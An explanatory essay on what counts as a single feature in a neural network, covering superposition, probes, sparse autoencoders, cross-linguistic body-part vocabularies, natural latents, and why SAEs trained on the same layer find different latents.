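# What makes something one feature in a neural network

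## What do researchers mean by one feature?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by examining the computations inside it. Researchers usually state their findings in terms of features. For example, they report that a language model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge or for Arabic text, and they explain the model's behaviour by how such features combine. But they use the word "feature" in several senses, so the same layer can have two features in one sense, four in another and twenty in a third.

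### Activations, directions and neurons

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list comes from a neuron, which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and usually passes the total through a simple function. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final output is good, but nobody specifies what the numbers in between should stand for.

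A direction is a fixed pattern across a layer's numbers, which can be present more or less strongly in an activation. To measure how strongly, researchers multiply the direction and the activation entry by entry and add up the results. In a layer of three neurons, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the activation (3, 5, 4) give a reading of 1.8 + 0 + 3.2 = 5. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, where a large reading means that the network represents the input as strongly involving fur. Some features, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, don't come in degrees, and a reading along the bridge's direction tracks how strongly the model represents the input as being about the bridge. Researchers can also add a direction to an activation and watch how the output changes, which they call steering.

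The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature. A neuron for blue would have an activation that was high whenever the word "blue" appeared and near zero otherwise. Increasing that activation would push the output towards blue things. Some neurons come close to this. Many others, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several things that look unrelated to humans.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons represent three features. Each feature has its own unit vector in a plane, and the vectors are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength *t* and the others are absent, the readings along the three vectors are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. A decoder that replaces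 negative readings with zero gets back *t*, 0 and 0, so nothing is lost. This depends on features seldom occurring together. If two are present at strength *t*, each reads as only *t*/2. If all three are present at strength *t*, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues take two features that each have their own neuron and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The mixing comes entirely from the choice of axes. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They also treat the assumption that features are directions as a useful approximation that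 holds in some settings. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than a single direction.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

If no single neuron corresponds to a feature, researchers need another way to find it. The older tool is the probe. A researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether a model is about to refuse a request, collects a layer's activations with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a successful probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer, not that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The researcher also sets the probe's boundary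 by deciding what counts as refusal before looking inside the network.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list of properties. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of one layer of the first. Its encoder converts an activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers, *z*, in which no entry can fall below zero. Each entry has its own direction, of fixed length, and the decoder adds these directions together in the proportions that *z* gives, so as to produce a copy of the original activation, *ĥ*. In the standard design, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

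$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The left-hand term is the error in the copy. The right-hand term is a penalty on every entry in use, which drives most entries to zero on any given input. The entries are the SAE's latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a feature. Researchers choose the length of the list and λ, the weight on the penalty, so they partly decide how many latents there are. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has trained an SAE with about 34 million latents.

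Latents come out of training without labels. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes a description, which researchers can then test on new text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, used another Claude model to write these descriptions and to predict from them where each latent would be active. The predictions were significantly better for 100 random latents than for 100 random neurons. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

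So SAEs pick up structure that individual neurons do not show. This does not show that each latent is a single feature, so a latent is best treated as a candidate feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that automatic labelling scores can be high even on random structure, and two SAEs trained on the same layer can return partly different latents.

### Definitions of "feature"

Interpretability researchers often define a feature as a building block of the network's computation, as a variable is a building block of a computer program. This is the most demanding definition, and a feature in this sense need not match anything a person would recognise in the input. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a loop counter, which does a simple, definite job in a program but matches no property of the input or output. Smith sees no reason why language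 models should lack such variables.

Building blocks are hard to identify, even in tiny networks. Researchers analyzing a network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) first described one component as multiplying sines and cosines, and its outputs fit that description well enough. A later guess was that it approximated squares and took their difference. Further work found that it was approximating an integral.

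In practice, most researchers use a looser definition: a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. Barez and colleagues formalize a version of this, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is associated with a concept, and whose activation predicts the presence or expression of that concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition is workable, but researchers must start from a concept to use it. Someone who lists forty dog breeds as concepts will look for forty features, rather than the one they would look for if they had listed only "dog". Barez and colleagues allow that a network's concepts may have no natural human description, but note that most research concentrates on those people readily understand.

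Theoretical work often assumes a set of features without asking what makes something one feature. Shi and colleagues analyse a model with *d* features of known values and study how well a layer narrower than *d* can store them. This is a good way to study storage, but it can't determine how many features a real network has, because *d* is an input to the theory. Joshi and colleagues instead call any subspace of a layer's representation (any line or plane through the origin, or its equivalent in more dimensions) a feature. By this definition, a layer has infinitely many features, and experiments are needed to find out which of them mean anything.

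### The state inside and the property outside

Some of the confusion arises simply because leading interpretability papers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in its input. Williams (2024) collects examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* An influential 2020 paper on image classifiers describes networks as consisting of features connected by weights. A 2022 paper on superposition gives as examples the colour red, a left-facing curve and a dog snout, which are things in the picture. Each paper also sometimes uses the word in the other sense.

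Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that carries the information, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in activation space, and the content is what the information is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Researchers who look for the layer that holds an image classifier's curve detectors are studying vehicles, while those who ask whether the classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things are studying content.

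Vehicles and contents need not match one to one. If one direction responds to every dog, an investigator may describe its content as "dog" or as a long list of breeds, but there is still only one vehicle. Several vehicles can also relate to the same content. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures in the network that bear on refusal. A claim that a network contains a feature is a claim about a vehicle, but researchers nearly always name the vehicle by its content, so it is easy to assume that the vehicle has the same boundaries as the name.

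### Counting eggs and cubes

A toy case from researchers' debates over the word "feature" shows how widely counts of features can differ. A vision model classifies the object in an image as a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Researchers examine one of its layers on twenty images. Suppose the layer has a colour direction *u* and a shape direction *v*, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Red adds *u* to the activation and blue subtracts it; a cube adds *v* and an egg subtracts it. A red cube therefore gives *u* + *v*, a blue egg gives −*u* − *v*, and the next layer uses both components to classify the object.

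A programmer would say this layer has two features, redness and cubeness, because those are the variables in the program. *u* + *v* is also a direction, and its reading is highest for red cubes, zero for red eggs and blue cubes, and lowest for blue eggs. Someone else could give each kind of object its own direction and describe exactly the same activations with four features, only one of which is present at a time. Or they could list what the layer does on each image, which gives twenty features and a complete account of the network's behaviour on these images.

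The building-block definition favours the two-feature account, at least if the next layer uses colour and shape separately. The looser definition also counts the objects as features, since a push along *u* + *v* moves the answer towards "red cube" just as a push along *u* moves it towards "red". The two-feature account lets us guess that a green cube will still register as a cube. The four-feature account gives no basis for predictions about green cubes, and the list of twenty gives none for any new image.

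An SAE might not choose the programmer's answer. Its latents cannot go negative, so representing colour and shape would take four of them (red, blue, cube, egg). Two would be active at strength 1 for every image, giving a sparsity penalty of 2. Four object latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, reconstruct the activations equally well with only one active at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The SAE's objective therefore favours the object latents, regardless of how the next layer uses the activation. Smith describes the same problem with three colours and three shapes, where an SAE with spare latents may learn the nine combinations instead of the six components. With enough latents, it could give every data point its own. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues more generally that the features a model uses in its computation need not form a dictionary for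 its activations.

### Where the boundaries might lie

Interpretability researchers often write as if the boundaries between features were in the network itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) quotes one survey on the search for "the true, disentangled features" and another on "carving neural networks at their joints". If the boundaries are in the network, the egg-and-cube layer has a definite number of features, good methods should converge on that number, and an SAE that returns four features when the layer has two is wrong.

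The boundaries may instead come from our taxonomy, the categories that people bring to the network. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that the explanations of mechanistic interpretability rest on "ontological scaffolds", meaning categories, relationships and labels that humans supply. Smith raises a related doubt by asking whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether the world has any natural division into simple concepts for a network to copy. If people do supply the boundaries, investigators with a different vocabulary would find different features with equally good support. The argument is stronger for labels than for the directions they name, because the direction *u* would affect the model's output even if nobody had called it "red".

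Williams and colleagues defend a third possibility, that several divisions are real and serve different purposes. Life scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the correct one. In the same way, the best division of a network for controlling its outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

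This pluralism has to reject some divisions, or it becomes hard to distinguish from the view that we draw the boundaries ourselves. Biologists have the same problem when they ask whether part of an organism is one character or several. In the egg-and-cube layer, we could group red cubes with blue eggs, and blue cubes with red eggs. This grouping is easy to state, but no direction in the plane of *u* and *v* gives both members of one pair a higher reading than both members of the other, so a later layer would have to compute it. A pluralist can therefore reject this grouping and still accept colours, shapes and objects as real divisions of the layer.

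## Are human ways of dividing the world into parts arbitrary?

The view that people supply the boundaries between features relies on the premise that we could have drawn human categories differently. We could have, but how differently depends on what we are dividing and why. A surveyor dividing a flat desert between two counties can put the line almost anywhere. If the land has two parallel ridges, either ridge makes a sensible border, but a line that zigzags between them does not. Purpose matters too. A flood engineer will divide the same land into river basins, while a school board will divide it by where the children live, and neither is mistaken.

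People might call a division arbitrary for different reasons. In a desert, a border could go anywhere. Among ridges, the terrain rules out some borders but leaves several possible. An engineer and a school board might divide the same land differently because they need a map for different purposes. Human categories would be worthless as evidence about a network only if they were like the border in the desert. If they are like borders among ridges, they are fallible evidence. If they depend on our purposes, we need to know whether those purposes also apply to the network.

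### Words for parts of the body

Words for body parts are a good test of this, because human bodies are much the same everywhere and every language has words for their parts. Earlier comparisons of these words relied on dictionaries and other secondary sources. *Cross-linguistic categorisation of the body* (Enfield, Majid and Van Staden, 2006) introduced fieldwork on ten languages that showed more precisely what each word covers.

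English has separate words for hand and arm, and so does Ngawun, an Aboriginal language of Queensland (*marl* and *palkal*). Czech speakers use *ruka* for both. Brown's *Hand and Arm* found a single word for the two in 228 of 617 languages. Using one word for both finger and hand is rarer, and Brown's *Finger and Hand* found it in 72 of 593 languages.

Some languages divide the body more finely than English does. Majid's *Comparing Lexicons Cross-Linguistically* describes Jahai, a language of the Malay Peninsula with no general words for the head, face, arm or leg. It has separate words for the upper arm and the lower arm, for the groove between the nose and the upper lip, and for a spectacle-shaped region around the eyes.

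Languages divide the body in different ways, but some groupings of body parts are much more common than others. In *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024) searched 1,028 language varieties for single words that cover two of 36 body parts. Of the 630 possible pairs, only 110 shared a word in any variety. Foot and leg share a word in 322 varieties and hand and arm in 255, but only one variety in the sample, Budukh, uses one word for both arm and leg. In all 20 language families they compared, the pairs that shared a word were most often neighbouring parts, ahead of parts with a similar shape or function.

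Tjuka and colleagues also measured how similarly language families group their words, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Body parts averaged 0.30, emotions 0.16 and colours 0.14, so families agree more about bodies than about emotions or colours, but they still differ a good deal. The method may understate the differences because it began with a list of 36 parts. The researchers could find words that merge parts on the list, but not a Jahai word for a region the list leaves out.

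Purposes may explain some of the remaining variation. According to the Max Planck Society's *Variability in human body vocabularies*, languages like Wolof emphasise what the hand and arm do together, such as throwing a ball, while languages like English emphasise visible breaks such as the wrist. Brown suggests that clothing also has an effect, because gloves and sleeves make the hand stand out. People need these more far from the equator, where 60 of 292 languages have one word for both hand and arm, compared with 170 of 328 nearer the equator. Majid warns that this pattern may be due to which languages are in the sample.

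But one word does not always mean one concept. Speakers of Manep, a Trans-New Guinea language, call both the head and the knee *kumu*, and nobody would conclude that they think a head and a knee are one part. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that Polish *ręce*, which covers hands and arms, likewise has two meanings, because everyone needs the concept of a hand to understand clapping or gloves. Majid thinks this argument confuses concepts with word meanings, since Polish speakers may all have a concept of the hand without having a separate word for it. Either way, we can't determine how many things people distinguish by counting their words, much as we can't determine how many features a layer has by counting its neurons.

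Colour words allow a more exact test, because researchers can chart the range of colours and see how each language divides it. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes work by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who calculated which divisions best balance accuracy and economy. Actual colour vocabularies came close to these divisions, and differed from each other mainly in how many terms they had. If that is right, a community's needs set the number of categories, but for any given number only some ways of dividing the colours work well.

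### Where people see parts

Vision seems to divide objects by a rule that does not depend on vocabulary. When two objects push into each other, such as a candle and the icing on a cake, they nearly always meet in an inward crease. Hoffman and Richards (1984) proposed in *Parts of recognition* that the visual system therefore treats inward creases as boundaries between parts. On a smooth surface, the boundaries fall where the surface curves inward most strongly. The rule divides a face in profile into forehead, nose, upper lip, lower lip and chin, although biologists have long argued over whether the chin is a part in their sense.

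The rule does not always give a single answer. An L-shaped block has only one inward crease, at the inside of the bend, and people see three reasonable ways to continue the cut from there. The parts people see also depend on scale and on what they take to be the object. At one scale the nose is a part of the face, and at a finer one a wart is a part of the nose. In the drawing of a goblet that is also two faces, every inward bend of a face is an outward bend of the goblet, so the same line divides into noses and lips or into a bowl and a stem. Hoffman and Singh (1997), in *Salience of visual parts*, added that how much a part stands out depends on its relative size, how far it protrudes and how strong its boundaries are.

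People also do not always name the parts they see. In Tidore, a language of the North Moluccas, the word for leg starts at the foot and stops three-quarters of the way up the limb, where there is no visible boundary. Majid and Van Staden compared Dutch, Japanese and Indonesian in *Can nomenclature for the body be explained by embodiment theories?* (2015) and concluded that the body's structure constrains the words for its parts but does not determine them.

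A crease is also poor evidence of how a part arose. Hoffman and Richards say they are not claiming that a nose was once separate from the face. Their rule describes how people divide a shape, but it doesn't show whether the resulting parts also grow or vary as units. Its great advantage is that it can find a part without a prior description of what the part looks like. For this reason, Hoffman and Richards preferred it to theories in which vision searches for items from a list of basic shapes, such as cylinders and spheres. Interpretability researchers have often worked from a list of features to look for.

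### Human labels in interpretability

One influential list of classes came with *Network Dissection* (2017), a method for finding out what single neurons in image classifiers respond to. The list merges labels from five datasets in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, so that every class corresponds to an English word. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a total of 1,197 classes. A black pixel that one of the datasets labels "left front cat leg" is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in the merged version, which omits "left" and "front".

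To label a neuron, the method marks the image regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the regions people labelled with each concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. In the version *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes, a neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If the two regions are the same size, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough.

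Suppose a neuron responds only to hands, so it matches the English label "hand" perfectly. If Czech speakers had labelled the images and outlined every *ruka* (the hand and arm together), the neuron would score 0.2 for *ruka*, assuming the hand makes up a fifth of the limb's area. That is five times the threshold, so the neuron would count as a *ruka* detector. Both labels give us true information about the neuron, but only the English one correctly marks the boundary of what it responds to. The Czech labels would be better for a neuron that responded to the whole limb.

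A fixed list of concepts cannot reveal any concept missing from it. *CoSy* (2024) points out that Network Dissection can assign only concepts from the labelled dataset, and only one to each neuron. Räz compares this to picking the best explanation from a bad lot, since the best available explanation may still be wrong. Researchers can instead look at the images and describe what they see, but the same region of an image usually fits several descriptions. For example, where we see an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

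Automatic labelling, which researchers now use for SAE latents, replaces the fixed list with any description a language model can write in a sentence or so. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model uses each description to distinguish passages that activate the latent from those that do not. The basic test is easy to pass because the inactive passages are random. If a latent responds only to poodles, the description "dogs" will do nearly as well as "poodles", because few random passages mention any dog. A harder test in the same study uses passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. This comes closer to testing where a latent's boundary lies.

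The judge's idea of a single property also matters. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model rate how good each latent is, and its instructions allow a list of terms only if they describe "one unified local property". Tjuka and colleagues found that Atlantic-Congo languages often have a single word for elbow and heel. A judge used to such a word might see a latent that responded to both as one property, while a judge used to English might see two. Researchers can also evaluate latents without describing them. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), an evaluator sees passages that activate a latent together with one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out, which still requires recognising what the other passages have in common.

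A good match to a label is evidence that a latent carries information about what the label describes, at least in passages like those in the test. But automatic scores can also reflect how researchers prepare the passages. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes stored test passages for GPT-2, an early language model, in which the strongest activation always falls on the ninth of 17 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a scorer could use position as a clue. One scorer's results did depend on how the passages were cut, though the study did not show that this changes how latents rank against each other.

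A good match is much weaker evidence about boundaries, because a broader, narrower or quite different label might fit the same passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a newer tool in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into text and another copy converts it back. As the title suggests, a text can identify an activation without explaining it, as a postcode identifies a house without describing it.

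### Concepts without names

Sometimes people have no word for what a network uses. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in its activations that separated its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept the directions that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did. Four leading grandmasters studied positions illustrating these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the concepts were new to human chess players but learnable.

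In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) conclude that we should coin new words. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. One of their words controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied. They want such words to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

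If we invent new words, we don't have to fit a network into existing English, but somebody still has to decide what each word covers. The researchers who studied AlphaZero partly decided this by choosing their two filters. Those filters make sense for teaching grandmasters, but somebody who wanted to predict AlphaZero's mistakes might have chosen others.

### Natural latents

The best formal case that some divisions are not up to us is John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents, which *Natural Latents* (2025) sets out. They use "latent" in its statistical sense, for an unobserved variable that helps to explain observations, and it need have nothing to do with an SAE. Suppose we observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

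- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

In symbols,

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0,$$

where *H*(Λ | *X*₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know *X*₁. In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately.

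For example, suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of biased coin, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. We draw a coin and flip it 2,000 times, and call the first 1,000 flips *X*₁ and the rest *X*₂. If *X*₁ contains 607 heads, we should expect about 600 in *X*₂, so the halves are not independent. But if we already know that this is a 60% coin, knowing about the 607 heads doesn't improve our prediction of *X*₂. The coin's kind therefore satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy almost exactly, because we can identify the kind from either half. A 60% coin gives 600 heads per thousand flips, give or take about 15, and has less than a one in a billion chance of giving fewer than 500.

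Other variables don't qualify. A complete record of *X*₁ satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because we can't work it out from *X*₂. A variable that always equals 1 satisfies redundancy, but knowing it leaves the halves as closely related as before, so it fails mediation. There may also be no natural latent. With only ten flips in each half, our best guess of the coin's kind from one half would be wrong about 27% of the time, so the kind would no longer qualify.

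Suppose two people agree on the probability of every sequence of flips but explain the flips with different latents. The theorem guarantees that if both latents are natural, each person can calculate the other's latent from their own. One may talk about the kind of coin and the other about whether the first half was mostly heads, and they will almost never disagree. A clumsier latent, such as the kind of coin together with the result of the first flip, would still include the kind of coin.

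The proof is short if the conditions hold exactly. Let *R* be any variable that we can calculate from either half, *X*₁ or *X*₂, and let *M* be any variable that makes the halves independent once its value is fixed. For a fixed value of *M*, anything we calculate from *X*₁ is independent of anything we calculate from *X*₂. We can calculate *R* from either half, so *R* must be independent of itself, which is possible only if *R* is constant. The value of *M* therefore determines the value of *R*. A natural latent has the properties of both *R* and *M*, so any two natural latents determine each other. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the conclusion.

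*Natural Latents* also suggests that systems with limited capacity will often come to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that carries all the information one part gives about the other. This is an intuitive expectation, not part of the theorem, and it needs to be tested empirically on separately trained networks.

Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem does not determine how many features there are. In the example of the egg and cube pictures, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the left and right halves of each picture. Suppose that each half reveals the object's colour and shape, and that the halves have nothing else in common. Colour and shape together are then a natural latent. But so is a single variable with the values red cube, blue cube, red egg and blue egg, because it carries the same information. The theorem identifies the information the halves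 share, but it treats these two descriptions as equivalent, so it does not determine whether that information consists of two features (colour and shape) or four (one for each kind of object).

### Who chooses the parts?

Choosing different parts can make colour alone the natural latent. For example, two small patches from the middle of the object both show its colour, but neither shows its shape. This illustrates a more general objection, that an observer has already chosen what to observe, at what scale, and where to divide it before the mathematics begins. Physicists call one such choice coarse-graining. They replace a detailed description with a rougher one, as when they describe a gas by its energy and volume instead of the position and speed of every molecule. According to the objection, different observers could group the detailed states differently and so arrive at different natural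 latents.

One reply is that choosing a question does not determine the answer. Anyone who splits the 2,000 flips into two large groups, such as halves or odd and even flips, will find the coin's kind, whatever their language or interests. Similarly, collisions between the molecules of a gas quickly scramble the details, after which its energy, volume and number of molecules are nearly all that helps anyone predict what the gas will do, however they describe it.

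This argument works well against the view that any division would do, because no choice of purpose will make the result of the first flip recoverable from the last thousand. It works less well against the view that the right division depends on our purpose, because the patches and the half-pictures give different answers and neither is wrong. We can ask how well a proposed division holds up when we choose the parts differently, and the coin's kind holds up very well.

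Shi and colleagues' rotated layer is a reason for caution about treating neurons as a network's natural parts, even though they look ready-made. If two unrelated features each have their own neuron, the neurons' activations are also unrelated, so there is no dependence for a shared latent to explain. Rotating the layer generally makes the activations depend on each other, although it changes only the choice of axes.

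## Do sparse autoencoders find one set of features or many?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for features without treating neurons as a layer's natural parts or starting from a list of human concepts, either of which can bias the search. If the boundaries between features are in the network, SAEs trained on the same layer should find roughly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that it has no alternatives, leaves nothing out and contains no unit that divides into smaller ones. Most of the evidence suggests that SAEs do not find such a set, though different SAEs learn latents that are too similar to be arbitrary.

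### Why training can favour compounds

The standard training objective penalises the total strength of the active latents as well as errors in the copy. With the coloured eggs and cubes, the strength penalty was lower for one latent per kind of object than for separate colour and shape latents. The difference grows as a compound latent covers more directions. For example, representing four perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, takes a total strength of 4 with separate latents but 2 with a single compound latent.

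Many newer SAEs have no such penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Compounds still have an advantage, because one compound uses one of the *k* places where separate latents would use two. That leaves room for another latent, which can reduce the error.

Two things limit the advantage of compound latents. They use up the dictionary, since ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 latents if each has its own, but 100 if each pair does. A compound latent can also reconstruct its components only in a fixed ratio. Suppose a latent combines two perpendicular directions equally. If one has strength 1 and the other has strength 2, the closest reconstruction is 1.5 of each, which leaves a tenth of the activation's squared length unexplained. A larger dictionary loosens both limits because it has room for more pairs and for several ratios of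 each. So a larger SAE will usually reconstruct activations more accurately, but its latents may be further from the features the network uses.

### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They measured how similar two latents were by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

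Adding a latent from the larger GPT-2 SAE to the smaller one usually made the smaller SAE's reconstructions more accurate if the latent's similarity to everything in the smaller SAE was below about 0.7. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's average error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on other inputs. That difference was twice as large as the larger SAE's on the same comparison. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

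Adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one usually made the reconstructions worse if its similarity to an existing latent was above 0.7, because it duplicated information. Replacing the existing latent with its counterpart from the larger SAE instead lowered the error on average. By alternately adding and swapping latents, the researchers converted the SAE with 768 latents into the one with 12,288 in stages.

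Some of the replacements resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as we would expect if the larger SAE had formed compounds. Leask and colleagues then trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. They used 2,304 meta-latents to describe 49,152 latents, with about four active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

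This shows that we can describe many latents as combinations of others, but not that the network builds them that way. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. It is also an SAE, with a chosen size and the same preference for sparse descriptions. A thing need not consist of the parts we use to describe it. We can locate a town as 30 kilometres north and 40 kilometres east of the capital, but the town isn't made of a northern part and an eastern part. A network that treated Einstein as a single thing might still represent him near scientists and Germans, because texts mention them in similar contexts.

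### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a general latent is often replaced by several specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a latent for mathematics might split into latents for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting through spelling, where the right answer is known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". They don't think this has to be a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful.

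They also found a less obvious problem, which they call feature absorption. Another of the Gemma SAEs has a latent that seems to respond to words starting with S, but it doesn't activate on "short". The SAE has a separate latent for "short", and that latent's direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Someone who looked only at the passages where the general latent is most active would label it "starts with S" and miss the exception.

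Chanin and colleagues trained a probe to find the model's direction for an initial S. The "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 to this direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But on the word "short" it was about five times as strong as the general latent usually is, so it added a similar amount of the direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model appears to spell "short" in the same way as other words with an initial S, even though the SAE gives it a separate latent.

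This happens because a compound latent lowers the sparsity penalty. The word "short" always begins with S. If each feature has strength 1, the penalty on that word is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a compound, and the penalty on other words stays the same. Unlike a dictionary of coloured shapes, this arrangement needs no extra latents. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger or sparser SAEs.

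Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, proved that splitting and absorption can both result from measuring sparsity one input at a time. Suppose a general feature has strength *z*₁, a specific one has strength *z*₂, and the specific latent takes over a share α of the general feature. The total strength is then

$$(1-\alpha)z_1+\sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2+z_2^2},$$

which is less than *z*₁ + *z*₂ whenever α is above zero. If both strengths are 1, the total falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 when α is a half and 1.41 when α is 1. A TopK SAE counts latents instead of adding up strengths, so it saves nothing until α reaches 1 and one latent does the work of two. Neither objective compares inputs, so neither penalises an SAE for treating "short" differently from "small". The proof assumes that the alternatives rebuild the activations equally well. It therefore shows which way the objective pushes,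 but not how far a trained SAE will go.

### Starting from a different seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

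For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs shared fewer latents when the dictionary was larger or more latents could be active at once, and more when training was longer. SAEs trained with a penalty on the total strength of their latents' activations also shared more latents than TopK SAEs did.

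Because these choices matter so much, no single percentage describes how stable SAEs are. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on a model smaller than Pythia 160M. With 64 latents active at a time, 64% of latents had a match in both of the other runs, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Having 256 active latents is hardly sparse, since the layer has only 512 neurons, and most of the latents at that setting were rarely or never active. Latents with many close neighbours reappeared more often than isolated ones, contrary to what Lim and colleagues had expected.

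SAEs trained on more data learn more similar latents, but some differences remain. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its SAEs recovered much of the behaviour of a fully trained SAE after 1% of the data, but needed far more before their latents became reproducible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that about 8% of latents still almost never reappeared after training on 10 billion tokens.

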